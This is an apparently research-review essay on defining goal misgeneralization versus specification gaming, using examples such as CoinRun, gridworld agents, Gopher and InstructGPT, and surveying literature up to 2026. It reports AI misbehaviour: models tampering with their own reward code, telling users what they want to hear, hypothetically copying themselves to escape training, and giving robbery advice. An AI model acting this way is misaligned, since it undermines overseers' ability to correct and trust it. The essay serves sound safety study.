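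Another of their experiments suggests that it could learn quickly. They trained an agent in a small, flat world with four spheres, without making the tasks harder as it improved. The agent learned to follow the expert, then to remember the route, and finally to work out the right order by trial and error, after which it was more efficient than the expert. Agents that had not first learned to follow never learned to work out the order. Learning to follow seems to give an agent a large head start on exploring for itself, and the tuning test requires this kind of advantage over learning from scratch. It is uncertain whether the head start is as large in the bigger and rougher worlds.

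The reward in this example was correct in every situation, since it penalized wrong spheres whoever led the agent to them. But the training tasks also shaped the agent. During the main training run, an automatic procedure adjusted their difficulty to keep CT between 0.75 and 0.85. When the agent learned well from the expert, the tasks became harder, and Bhoopchand and colleagues observed that this kept it from becoming independent. They succeeded in training the copying agent they wanted, but they still call its behaviour with bad demonstrations "objective misgeneralisation". They find this behaviour unsurprising, because the agent had met only near-perfect experts, and suggest also training it with clumsy experts and experts with other objectives.

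### Shields and trees

Shah and colleagues built two gridworlds to produce the failure. In Monster Gridworld, the agent gets 1 point for each apple it collects and loses 1 point whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points. If a monster reaches an agent that has a shield, the monster and the shield disappear and the agent loses no points. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once they are gone.

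The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps and tested it on episodes of 200. Monsters are usually still present during the first 25 steps, so shields were valuable for most of its training. In the long episodes, it destroyed the monsters but kept collecting many shields it no longer needed. It also collected apples, but an agent trained on episodes of 100 steps switched almost completely to apples once the monsters were gone.

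The comparison is useful because both agents had the same reward function, which was correct throughout. Their episodes differed in length, so one agent experienced a world without monsters more often than the other. The agent that collected surplus shields can clearly navigate to objects, like the one that collected surplus keys, so a little training on longer episodes would probably correct it.

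Tree Gridworld has no separate training and testing phases, so the agent never stops learning. It earns reward by chopping down trees. Trees grow back, but only very slowly when few remain, so the best policy is to chop them sustainably. At first the agent is too unskilled to deplete the trees. As it becomes skilled, it chops as fast as it can and wipes out almost all of them, and its reward collapses. The trees eventually return and the agent learns to harvest them more slowly.

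Shah and colleagues apply their definition by treating everything the agent has experienced so far as training and what it does next as the test. While the agent was clumsy, "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" led to the same actions, and the reward was accurate for each of those actions. The agent's growing skill then caused the distribution shift. The mistake is temporary in the gridworld, but further learning would not help if the trees could never grow back. A more capable system might also prevent further learning, for instance by copying itself to a computer where nobody is training it.

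One reader objected that these are failures of capability, because an agent that can't adapt when its environment changes will fail, and the tree-chopping agent had to make the mistake once to learn from it. The objection is reasonable for Tree Gridworld. The agent was physically able to chop more slowly, but it would have had to predict a shortage it had never experienced to know that it should. Under DeepMind's definition, the agent is capable if a small amount of tuning would have taught it restraint. Its eventual recovery shows that it could learn restraint, but only after a long period with hardly any trees.

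### Two language models

Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a large language model that DeepMind had announced in 2021, to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 by first asking the user for the values of the unknowns. The prompt contained ten example dialogues, each with exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When an expression had none, it still asked at least one question, such as "What's 6?", before answering.

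The ten dialogues serve as the training data here, although Gopher's weights never changed. "Ask about whatever you don't know, then calculate" and "ask something, then calculate" both fit all ten. Gopher's arithmetic and questions remained fluent, which suggests that the failure was more than confusion. Condition 1 is easier to test here than in the other examples, because rewriting a prompt counts as tuning. Adding a dialogue with no unknowns would show whether Gopher could answer directly. It is less clear how s supplies the intended goal, because nobody scored Gopher's answers in order to change its weights. The intended goal comes mostly from the researchers' own view that needless questions are bad.

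The DeepMind researchers were least sure about InstructGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022. OpenAI had trained it on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it would give detailed advice on how to rob a grocery store. That looks like a competent system doing something that would have earned a low rating. But OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness ahead of the other two aims during training, so they might have rewarded such advice. If so, the feedback was incorrect and the behavior was specification gaming.

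The DeepMind team asked InstructGPT's developers, who guessed that the ratings would have varied widely between raters. The team then proposed classifying the case by asking how raters would have reacted if the model had politely declined. If they would have preferred a refusal, the model misgeneralized its goal; otherwise it gamed its specification. That question may not have a single answer if the raters disagreed. The team expected such cases to become harder to classify as systems grew more complicated, because it would require gathering the actual ratings and working out what people would have said about answers the model never gave.

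### CoinRun again

Shah and colleagues also repeated the CoinRun experiment, varying where the coin could appear in training. The agent that had only seen the coin at the end of a level failed in the same way as the 2021 agent, and in the failures they show, it received no reward before time ran out. Another agent, trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level, learned to get the coin wherever they put it, including in parts of the level where it had never seen one.

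The DeepMind result shows that varying the coin's position within one part of the level can be enough, at least in this game, whereas the maze agents had needed a fairly large region of cheese positions. The videos illustrating both agents are hand-picked, but Shah and colleagues also published randomly selected ones.

### How hard the examples were to find

On the Alignment Forum, Maximilian Kaufmann asked how much adjustment the results had needed. Shah replied from memory that InstructGPT and the agent with the anti-expert had needed none, since nobody had set out to make them fail. Monster Gridworld had needed considerable adjustment. The team wanted from the beginning to produce an agent that overvalued shields, but early agents ran away from the monsters, so the team made the monsters faster. Other agents seemed to wander at random, perhaps because apples and shields were so close together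 that planning a route brought little benefit.

Tree Gridworld began as a version of Monster Gridworld in which the agent never stops learning. The team couldn't find an algorithm that worked there, and most agents never even learned to collect shields. They eventually gave up on shields and monsters and used trees. For Gopher, they guessed that a model might come to value gathering information for its own sake if a task always required it, and this idea worked immediately.

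Many other ideas never produced an example good enough to publish. In one, the team suspected that a language model that summarized news articles would learn that summaries should state facts about the world, and might then invent facts when summarizing essays that contained none. The model sometimes did this, but its behaviour was generally too strange for the team to conclude that it was competently pursuing any one goal, so it didn't clearly meet condition 3 of their definition.

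The published examples are therefore a selection. They show that the failure can happen even when feedback in training is correct, but not how often it happens. Another reader concluded that models stay this competent while pursuing a wrong goal only in unusual circumstances. Shah agreed about the systems of 2022 but not about future ones, which he expected to be more general and more competent.

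## Which failures each definition counts

The three definitions agree on most of the published examples. The table applies each definition as written, without what the papers add in their abstracts and introductions.

| Case | 2021 definition | ICML definition | DeepMind's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent follows a partner that visits the spheres in a bad order | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| The same agent gets stuck when it sees the world upside down | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
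| CoastRunners boat circles for points | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| Gopher asks needless questions | Does not count (no reinforcement learning) | Does not count (no reinforcement learning) | Counts |
| Classifier calls any animal in snow a wolf | Does not count (no reinforcement learning) | Does not count (no reinforcement learning) | Counts |
| Agent runs to the end of the level and misses an invisible coin | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
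| CoinRun agent runs past a visible coin | Counts | Counts | Probably counts |
| Boat trained on points heads for the finish line instead | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| InstructGPT explains how to rob a grocery store | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Agent walks onto lava, which its reward function favours but training never contained | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| System forces programmers to accept worthless changes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

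### The clear cases

The agent with the bad partner crosses the terrain skilfully but loses reward as it enters one sphere after another. It would have done better by doing nothing, which usually earns a reward of 0 or 1. DeepMind's definition also requires that the agent could quickly learn to find the right order on its own, and other training runs with this kind of agent make that likely.

When its view is turned upside down, the same agent gets stuck near the top of the map. Everyone calls this a capability failure, but it could meet a literal reading of DeepMind's three conditions for goal misgeneralization. The agent's behaviour fits the goal "stay near the top of the map", and a little training on upside-down images might well restore its skill. Shah and colleagues chose only examples in which the model scores nearly as well as possible on some non-trivial task, and that criterion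 rules this case out. The ICML definition excludes it only if the observer gives goals like "stay here" a low prior probability.

None of the three definitions counts the CoastRunners boat, because it outscored human players on the reward it was trained on. The first two definitions require low reward, and the third requires behaviour that is inconsistent with the scoring function.

### Questions and snow

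Only DeepMind's definition covers Gopher's question "What's 6?", because Gopher had no reward function to score low on. The ten example dialogues in its prompt left open whether Gopher should always ask something first. But the prompt also included an instruction to give the value of the expression once all the variables were known, and an expression without variables meets that condition from the start. The instruction therefore settled what Gopher should do, yet its output followed the pattern in the examples.

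Shah and colleagues take more cases from image classification. In one, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, and deliberately chose wolf pictures that all had snow in them. The classifier labeled a picture "wolf" if it contained snow and "husky" otherwise. The intended goal was to detect wolves, and the misgeneralized goal was to detect snow. The two goals lead to different labels for a husky in the snow or a wolf on grass.

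The only capability Shah and colleagues list for this classifier is detecting features in images, which is a weaker capability than telling the two animals apart. The classifier would meet DeepMind's capability condition if a few images of wolves on grass were enough to retrain it to tell them apart. That seems plausible, but they report no such test.

Some of their other classifiers fit the definition less well. One was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler. Another was more likely to find pneumonia in X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients. Under DeepMind's definition, a model's behaviour is consistent with a goal only if it does the corresponding task well, and a classifier that leans towards "malignant" when a ruler is present may still be a poor ruler detector. Langosco and colleagues also noted that agents that pursue the wrong goal resemble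 classifiers that rely on unreliable features, and they called both "competent misgeneralization". They didn't try to separate goal from capability in classifiers, and the ruler case suggests that this is hard to do.

### When the intended goal is out of reach

Suppose developers train a CoinRun agent with an invisible coin that always lies at the right-hand end of the level, then move the coin, still invisible, to the middle. The agent dodges the enemies, reaches the end and misses the coin. It gets a low reward while capably pursuing something else, so the 2021 and ICML definitions both cover this failure. Under DeepMind's definition, this is a capability failure, because quick tuning could not teach the agent where an invisible coin is.

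DeepMind's flight-booking assistant shows the same thing, and every part of it can be inspected. It consists of three weights, for cost, stops and night flights, so Shah and colleagues define "tuning" as changing those weights. The assistant is capable of booking the most expensive flight, because setting the weights to [1, 0, 0] makes it do so. It isn't capable of finding the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because none of its features records them. If the traveller had wanted that trip all along, the assistant would have a capability problem, even if it reliably booked something else.

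Shah and colleagues argue that excluding such cases picks out the situations they are concerned about more precisely. The exclusion helps with choosing a remedy, since there is little point in correcting the goal of an agent that can't see coins, but it seems worse as a guide to danger. Langosco and colleagues worry that an agent with the wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, and the agent needs only the skills that serve the wrong goal to do so. For example, being unable to manage a company's finances well doesn't make a system safer if it is very good at moving money.

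The original CoinRun agent behaves much like the one with the invisible coin. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, they also tested their agent with an invisible coin, and over 1,000 episodes it earned nearly the same reward as with a visible one. They take this to mean that the agent gets coins only by bumping into them. The 2021 team said that their agents had not learned the general capability of pursuing the coin, and Langosco and colleagues suggest that such an agent "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere". The 2021 team also looked inside a CoinRun network and found several features that responded to coins, but some also responded to buzzsaws or coloured ground, and none seemed to detect the coin independently of its surroundings.

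So the best-known example of goal misgeneralization could be a capability failure under Shah and colleagues' definition, although they list it as goal misgeneralization. One could settle this by briefly training the finished agent on levels with moved coins and comparing it with an agent trained from scratch, but Shah and colleagues don't report doing so. Their agents that learned to get the coin anywhere had seen it in varied places throughout training. This shows that the network can learn the task, but not that the original agent was close to learning it.

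Armstrong and colleagues come closest to a measurement, though they had a different purpose. Their company's agent got more coins than the standard agent after training with moved coins for only 100,000 steps, 0.05 percent of the number used in standard training. It used a reward it had estimated itself. A more cautious version, which had no human help and pursued the average of two candidate rewards, got the coin in 65.42 percent of test levels, also more than the standard agent. The examples they show are more informative than these figures. In one level, their agent turns back for a coin that the standard agent leaves behind. In another, it jumps straight to a coin near some monsters while the standard agent stays back on the left.

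An untrained agent could hardly learn to get through levels in 100,000 steps, so the tuning looks quick compared with learning from scratch. But Armstrong and colleagues trained no agent from scratch for comparison, their algorithm is proprietary, and their agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. DeepMind's definition sets no threshold for doing the task "well", so it is unclear whether this agent qualifies. CoinRun probably passes the capability test, though nobody collected the evidence for that purpose.

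The case is somewhat stronger for mazes, because the network that Mini and colleagues studied usually reached cheese outside the region where it had found cheese in training. But that region was larger than the single corner where the 2021 agent had found cheese, so the result doesn't carry over directly to that agent.

Experimenters usually check something easier. In two of their games with cheese, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that agents from every training method earned high returns on levels where the proxy and the reward agree. This shows that the agents can navigate, but not whether they could find cheese somewhere new.

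### A boat that does what everyone wanted

Suppose developers train a boat on the CoastRunners score, with the targets laid out along the course so that racing well earns points. They then move all the targets into the lagoon. The boat ignores the targets and finishes first. It scores very poorly but races well, as the developers wanted.

By the 2021 wording, the boat's behavior is an objective robustness failure. The boat gets a low reward because it continues to act capably while appearing to optimize a different reward. It doesn't meet the score test that Koch, Langosco and colleagues use to recognize misspecification, because it scores poorly.

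The ICML definition also counts the boat as a failure, since it requires only a low reward and goal-directed behaviour. In the text, the "intended objective" is the training reward R, so the boat has abandoned the intended objective even though it does what its designers intended. DeepMind's definition has the same problem. Its "intended goal" is set by s, which here is the score, so all three conditions hold: the boat could probably learn to circle in the lagoon after a little tuning, it doesn't do so, and its behaviour is consistent with another goal, winning the race.

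This cannot have been intended in any of the papers. The ICML abstract refers to an agent that pursues "the wrong goal", and DeepMind's abstract refers to an undesired goal and bad performance in new situations, but the definitions omit those words.

Richard Ngo, in *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022), adds the missing condition. He sorts what a policy might do in a new environment into four groups:

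- It behaves incompetently, which is a capability failure.
- It behaves competently and desirably, which is aligned behaviour.
- It behaves competently but undesirably and gets a high reward, which is reward misspecification.
- It behaves competently but undesirably and gets a low reward, which is goal misgeneralization.

The racing boat belongs with aligned behaviour. Ngo explains in a footnote that he chose the wording so that the groups wouldn't overlap. He points out that if all competent behaviour with a low reward counted as inner misalignment, the label would also cover policies that do what people want, which he finds odd.

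Ngo's extra condition means a researcher must ask what people wanted before scoring an agent, which the 2021 test doesn't require. It also classifies two boats differently even though they may have learned in exactly the same way, because whether anyone likes the substitute goal is partly luck. A researcher studying how training produces goals has good reason to keep the racing boat in the data, while someone collecting examples of harm should leave it out.

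### InstructGPT and the grocery store

OpenAI built InstructGPT by further training an earlier model, GPT-3. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 produced more questions like it, including one about getting away with murder, while InstructGPT gave detailed advice. InstructGPT's tendency to answer therefore came from the further training, and the classification of this failure depends on what that training rewarded.

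Shah and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT's training data included few harmful questions. If so, "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer if the question is harmless" would have earned much the same ratings, and InstructGPT learned the wrong one. Alternatively, raters may have seen such questions and either rewarded detailed answers or, as the developers guessed, disagreed among themselves.

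When raters disagree, hiring a few different ones could change how the case is classified, with hardly any change in the model. If six in ten raters would have preferred the advice to a refusal, the advice was mildly rewarded, which makes the case specification gaming. If only four in ten would have, it was mildly penalized, which makes the case goal misgeneralization.

The 2021 and ICML definitions apply here too, since OpenAI used reinforcement learning. It first trained a reward model to predict the ratings, then trained InstructGPT to score well on it. Anyone with access to the reward model could therefore compute R for the grocery store answer without asking any raters. But the reward model was itself trained on limited data, and might have given a high score to robbery advice that most raters would have rejected. The answer would then count as misspecification under the 2021 test. Under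 DeepMind's definition, the result depends on whether s means the reward model or the people it was supposed to imitate.

The capability condition is no obstacle in this case. A short instruction could almost certainly have got InstructGPT to decline.

### Feedback that is right in training and wrong elsewhere

In the grocery store case, nobody knows what the feedback was, but a reward function can cause trouble even when it is written down for everyone to read. Suppose a gridworld agent gets points for reaching a target by a short route, and its designers have also mistakenly assigned 100 points to stepping on lava. No training level contains lava, so every reward the agent receives in training is correct. The agent then meets a level with lava between it and the target and walks straight across, treating the lava as ordinary ground.

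None of the three definitions counts this case. The agent gets a high reward and its behaviour is consistent with s. It looks like specification gaming, which Shah and colleagues describe as a case where the best behaviour for the scoring function is undesirable. But they also say that specification gaming comes from incorrect feedback, and this agent never received any incorrect feedback. Correcting the 100 points before training would have produced the same agent. With the corrected function, its walk across the lava would be a failure to pursue the training reward and might well count as goal misgeneralization, so the agent's category depends on a number that had no effect on it.

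If the agent walks around the lava instead, it becomes another racing boat: it does what everyone wants and scores low.

This problem arises without a written function in the case of the programmers who accept changes to a company's software. Whether the case counts as a failure depends on whether R or s stands for the programmers finding a change useful or for their accepting it. Ngo notes that extending the original reward to new situations gets harder as the shift gets larger. It is easy enough to score a Go program that trained against other programs and now plays humans. When a system moves from simulations to the real world, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward, even for human evaluators.

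### Is ambiguous data a bad specification?

A more basic objection is that if the training data leave open what the designers want, the designers haven't specified it, so the failure is a misspecification after all.

In *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, John Wentworth argues that if the training process optimizes successfully, a failure to generalize from training to deployment is always an outer alignment failure, whether or not the trained system runs a search of its own. His examples treat evolution as the designer and genetic fitness as the objective. He classes birth control as an outer alignment failure and masturbation as an inner one. The reasoning seems to be that birth control is new, so even perfect selection in the ancestral environment wouldn't have guarded against it, while masturbation was there all along and selection failed to remove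 it. By that standard the CoinRun agent is an outer alignment failure, because it learned its training levels about as well as anyone could ask and the problem was the choice of levels.

Part of the disagreement is about words. In an example from *on the confusion between inner and outer misalignment*, people feel that the training process should prevent a narrow system from kidnapping, without their having to supply training data against it, but that for a general system this belongs in the specification. The post recommends deciding beforehand how to divide responsibility between the reward function and the training process. Writers have divided it in opposite ways. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, says that goal misspecification often results from under-specification. DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*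 (2025) instead names under-specification as a cause of goal misgeneralization, and traces misalignment to a specification that is "either incorrect (SG) or underspecified (GMG)", where SG means specification gaming and GMG means goal misgeneralization.

That last phrase partly supports the objection, because it describes both failures as faults of the specification. The ICML paper does the same. Discussing the yellow gem and the red line, Langosco and colleagues write that more varied environments or a different inductive bias may be needed "to specify the intended OOD behavior", where OOD means outside the training distribution.

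However the failure is labelled, the CoinRun agent and the CoastRunners boat need different fixes. The CoinRun reward needs no correction because it gives 10 points for the coin wherever it is, so the designers have to change the levels or the way the network learns. To fix the boat, they have to change what earns points.

Every training set is also ambiguous to some degree. Shah and colleagues mention in a footnote that the weights [0.999, −5, 2] fit the flight assistant's training data as well as [1, −5, 2] do, and so do countless others. If ambiguous data made a specification bad, every system that learns from examples would have a bad specification, and the term would no longer distinguish some of these systems from others.

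Finally, the training data in some of these failures weren't strictly ambiguous. The Monster Gridworld agent trained on short episodes collected some apples and was rewarded for them, but was never rewarded for picking up a shield, so, as Shah and colleagues point out, it had the information it needed to tell the two goals apart. It overvalued shields anyway, because an agent that did so still performed well in training.

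Wentworth could accept that example. An agent that misses something its training data contain has been imperfectly optimized, and he would call the result an inner alignment failure. His definition would then divide DeepMind's category, separating CoinRun from Monster Gridworld. That distinction is useful for deciding whether to collect new data or make better use of existing data, but it is not the distinction between a wrong reward and a right one.

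### Shah's argument against sorting

In October 2022, Shah and his co-authors used the gaps between ideal, design and revealed objectives to distinguish specification gaming from goal misgeneralization. Three months later, in *Pop quiz* (2023), he advised against classifying arbitrary failures this way. The quiz about the programmers comes from that post.

Shah objected that the three objectives require knowing what rewards the designers would have given in situations that never came up. A commenter replied that one can often find out by querying the reward function or asking the raters. The commenter thought the real problem was that a reward nobody gave had no influence on the model, so it is silly to classify the model's failures by it. Shah agreed that this was another good reason for scepticism. The lava example has the same problem.

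He then considers sorting by whether the feedback on the actual training data was good. This avoids hypothetical situations and matches the remedies, but it still involves hypothetical actions, because someone has to work out what reward the system would have received in a training situation if it had, say, left out a requested feature to avoid a security hole. The InstructGPT case has the same problem. It is also unclear how many pieces of bad feedback turn a failure from inner into outer.

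One reader pointed out that a superintelligence might cause a catastrophe during training, with good feedback and no distribution shift, and that the scheme does not cover this case. Shah responded by treating everything before the system starts acting on its plan as training and everything after as the test, as he and his colleagues had done with Tree Gridworld. He granted that "generalization" would be a misleading name for the problem if the later inputs were identical to earlier ones.

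Ngo had proposed looking for the main cause. One version of his idea is to ask how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent the misbehaviour. This works well in extreme cases. Taking away the points for targets would stop the boat from circling, while no correction to the CoinRun reward would help as long as the coin stays beside the wall. Shah considers this an improvement for thinking about failures informally, but says there is often no single root cause.

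Later examples support him. DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes models that researchers trained in environments where they could get away with minor specification gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. Occasionally the models then tampered with their own code to change their reward function. The paper presents this as a combination of specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. Tampering also makes any test based on a low score ambiguous, because the score is high under the altered reward function and may be very low under the original. Ngo puts tampering in a separate category, while Bengio and colleagues treat it as a kind of goal misgeneralization.

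DeepMind's hypothetical examples have shifted in the same way. In 2022, Shah and colleagues imagined a system that came to value having its code changes merged, although programmers had compared its proposals for quality. They presented this as pure goal misgeneralization. The 2025 document describes a similar system that learns to get its changes deployed, but whose training also rewarded changes with subtle faults. It lists incorrect inputs alongside flawed cognition.

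Shah still calls CoastRunners a clear case of specification gaming and CoinRun a clear case of goal misgeneralization. Otherwise, he would use the two ideas to organize a plan: decide what good feedback is, build a process that gives it, then search for new situations in which the system would act badly and fix its behavior there. He would rather discuss feedback quality, the data distribution and information the model has that its overseers lack, instead of using the terms "outer" and "inner". The quiz is weak evidence that researchers are confused, as he partly admits in a footnote, because the people who took it quickly changed their minds after discussing it.

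His argument is a stronger objection to DeepMind's subtitle than to its definition. The definition's three conditions require a scoring function that extends to the test setting, which is itself a problem, but they don't require anyone to establish that the specification was correct.

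## 2022 to 2026: which framing later work adopted, and why

In 2023 Shah advised against sorting arbitrary failures into specification gaming and goal misgeneralization, but later writers have mostly continued to do so, using the name he proposed. DeepMind's account also included a one-sentence definition, given in its paper's abstract, and formal criteria for deciding which cases count. It is less clear that later writers adopted these, because they can use the name and the pairing with specification gaming without them.

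Sixteen works from 2022 to 2026, thirteen of them from the last two years, give some idea of how far later work has adopted each part of the definitions. The sample combines documents already known to use the term with results of arXiv searches for phrases from the definitions. It is not random, and the searches favour works that repeat one of the original definitions, so the sample can show that researchers use the term in a certain way but not how many do.

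Citation counts would be a poor measure of which 2022 paper's framing later work adopted, because at least nine of the sixteen works draw on both papers. The arXiv record of Langosco and colleagues has seven versions, from May 2021 to January 2023, so a citation of that record can refer to the 2021 text or the rewritten one. The paper appears in reference lists under "Langosco" or "Di Langosco", with a date of 2022 or 2023.

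All sixteen works use the name "goal misgeneralization", which makes it the most clearly adopted element. But the ICML paper had used it since 23 June 2022, more than three months before Shah and colleagues published theirs, so its spread isn't evidence that later work preferred either paper's account.

### The pairing with specification gaming

In their abstract, Langosco and colleagues contrast goal misgeneralization with capability failures, which they say earlier research had mostly studied. The abstract by Shah and colleagues begins with specification gaming, then presents goal misgeneralization as another way for a system to end up with an undesired goal.

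Most of the later works follow the second arrangement. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* names specification gaming and goal misgeneralization as the two possible sources of misalignment, and Hadshar's 2023 review lists the same two. Others use "misspecification" instead of "specification gaming", including Dorn and colleagues, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which is sceptical of arguments for catastrophe. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) divides the literature into "objective specification failures" and generalisation gaps.

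The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which is written for policymakers, has a short box on how misalignment arises. Goal misspecification occurs if the goal that a developer or user gives a model is an imperfect proxy for the intended one. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if a model draws "incorrect general lessons from its training data". The report uses the CoinRun experiment as an example of goal misgeneralisation.

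The box doesn't mention that the reward for the coin was correct. Its definition is also broader than any of the three original ones. A model that learned a faulty rule for long division has also drawn an incorrect general lesson, but that would be a capability failure. Only the coin example conveys that the system stays competent.

Writers who use the pairing also disagree about how its two terms differ. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, compares two students. One copies homework for a good grade, which is reward hacking. The other has made "getting an A+" a goal and cheats in the final exam, which is goal misgeneralization. Krakovna and colleagues had used much the same copying student to explain specification gaming. In the survey, the grades reward cheating in both cases, and the students differ only in whether they have internalized the goal. DeepMind's distinction depends on whether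 the feedback was correct, so it would not separate the two students.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) covers both failures under one heading. Its example for language-model agents is feedback that rewards the appearance of a correct answer instead of a completed task. DeepMind would call the result specification gaming, because the feedback is incorrect. By contrast, *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) studies a reward that is correct on every training example. It calls the failure goal misgeneralization but uses "reward hacking" in its title, and notes that language-model researchers use that name for the broader family of failures.

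Some authors kept the ICML paper's contrast with capability failures. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), by Richard Ngo and colleagues, gives a practical reason for it. If a system plans with two learned models, one that predicts the outcome of each action and one that scores those outcomes, better predictions should reduce capability failures. But they could make goal misgeneralization worse, because if the scoring model consistently favours the wrong outcomes, the system becomes more effective at reaching them.

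The two kinds of failure are harder to separate in the planners that *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. These planners propose their own targets and estimate whether they can reach them. Estimating this well is a capability, but a planner that overestimates its chances may also choose a target it should have rejected, so better estimates reduce both kinds of failure. The paper treats the ICML division as a sensible abstraction from behaviour, but it uses "goal" to mean the planner's explicit targets, a narrower meaning than Langosco and colleagues intended.

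### The one-sentence definition

The ICML paper's definition has lasted at least as well as DeepMind's. The ICML abstract says the failure occurs when a reinforcement learning agent "retains its capabilities out-of-distribution yet pursues the wrong goal". In DeepMind's definition, a learned program "competently pursues an undesired goal" that leads to good performance in training but bad performance in new situations. This also explains why nobody noticed the problem earlier, but the ICML definition is shorter and puts the contrast between capability and goal first.

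Seven of the sixteen works are closer to the ICML wording. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes it exactly and cites Shah and colleagues for companion demonstrations. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites both papers and studies language models, which the ICML experiments didn't include, but it still describes agents that keep their capabilities and pursue the wrong objective. *Institutional AI* (2026) uses nearly the same words. *AI Deception* and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* paraphrase the contrast, and *Brain-Inspired Planning* uses it to distinguish two kinds of failure.

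*An Aristotelian ontology* repeats the idea less accurately. It describes agents that pursue other goals "while maintaining their capabilities on the training distribution", which also fits an agent that becomes useless everywhere else. The paper later corrects this by explaining that the model stays competent instead of acting randomly.

Five works are closer to DeepMind's 2022 definition, because they emphasize a goal that fits the training situations and goes wrong afterwards. One of them is a 2025 DeepMind document, which drops the word "competently" and describes a learned goal that fits the training data but leads to "undesired outputs in new situations". Shah is its first author, and three of his six co-authors from 2022 also worked on it, so it shows continued use by the same people more than adoption by others.

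The table compares thirteen of the works. Its last column records whether a work's description of the failure includes a correct specification.

| Work | Draws on | Closest wording | Correct specification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* | Both papers | Mixed | No |
| *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* | Both papers | DeepMind | Yes, in its example |
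| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Both papers | DeepMind | No, "underspecified" |
| *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* | ICML paper | ICML | No |
| *AI Deception* | Both papers | ICML | No |
| *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* | ICML paper | ICML | No |
| *Institutional AI* | Both papers | ICML | Yes |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Coin experiment | Its own | No |
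| *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* | Keys-and-chests experiment | None | No |
| *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* | Both papers | ICML | No |
| *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* | Both papers | ICML | In a theorem, not in its definition |
| Mishra and colleagues | Both papers | DeepMind | Yes |
| *The Veto Variable* | Both papers | ICML | Yes |

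Of the other three works, Hadshar's and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describe goals that match the intended ones in training but differ from them in deployment. Dorn and colleagues write that the failure often stems from underspecification.

Most of these descriptions omit the condition that the specification is correct, which DeepMind put in its subtitle. Some of the works that include it apply it to material from the ICML paper. *Superintelligent Agents* cites Shah and colleagues for the term but explains "correctly specified" with the coin example, in which the agent gets a reward if and only if it collects the coin. *The Veto Variable* credits Langosco and colleagues with showing that an agent can learn the wrong objective under a correctly specified reward, and cites DeepMind's subtitle as emphasizing this.

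That credit is fair. Koch, Langosco and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a perfectly specified reward would not solve the problem, and Langosco and colleagues repeated in the ICML paper that optimizing a reward does not guarantee that a model learns to pursue it. DeepMind gave the idea more prominence and used it to distinguish goal misgeneralization from specification gaming.

### The formal criteria

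None of the sixteen works applies DeepMind's three conditions, and none of their definitions requires that the system be able to achieve the intended goal. None applies the ICML paper's formal test either. *Institutional AI* mentions the test's agent and device mixtures, but describes them as a framework in which behavioural objectives differ from intended ones "despite correct specifications". The mixtures only measure whether behaviour looks goal-directed and don't refer to the intended objective or to how anyone specified it.

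Researchers who need a precise criterion tend to write their own. Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote one for games with a proxy, and Brown and Young replaced the single goal with a ranking. In June 2026 Korbinian Friedl and colleagues gave a general definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They model the environment as a diagram of causes and effects, and a distribution shift as a change in the probabilities of some of its variables. They treat an agent as a rule that produces a policy for every possible shift.

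Let U be the objective used in training. The agent misgeneralizes its goal on a set of new distributions if:

1. its policies are optimal for U on every training distribution;
2. its policies on the new distributions are optimal for some other objective Ũ, but very far from optimal for U.

The danger arises when U and Ũ share optimal policies in training but differ outside it. The paper's proof that training may produce such an agent relies on this condition.

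Friedl and colleagues' definition keeps the structure of the 2021 definition, in which an agent scores badly on one objective because it capably pursues another. Definition 2.1 in the ICML paper had left out the second objective. Friedl and colleagues also drop the probabilities over agents and devices, and they have no equivalent of DeepMind's tuning test.

The definition is stricter than its predecessors because it requires optimal policies. CoinRun agents fail the first condition because they sometimes died in training levels, and the Monster Gridworld agent fails it because it overvalued shields during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had avoided this problem by allowing a small shortfall from the best possible return.

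The definition is also too loose in one respect. If Ũ gives every outcome the same value, every policy is optimal for Ũ, so an agent that was perfect in training and flails afterwards meets the second condition. Friedl and colleagues exclude such an objective from their proof by requiring that every policy optimal for Ũ do very badly on U in some situation. But that requirement is not part of the definition, and adding it would not exclude an objective that rewards exactly the flailing, which is the bottle cap problem again.

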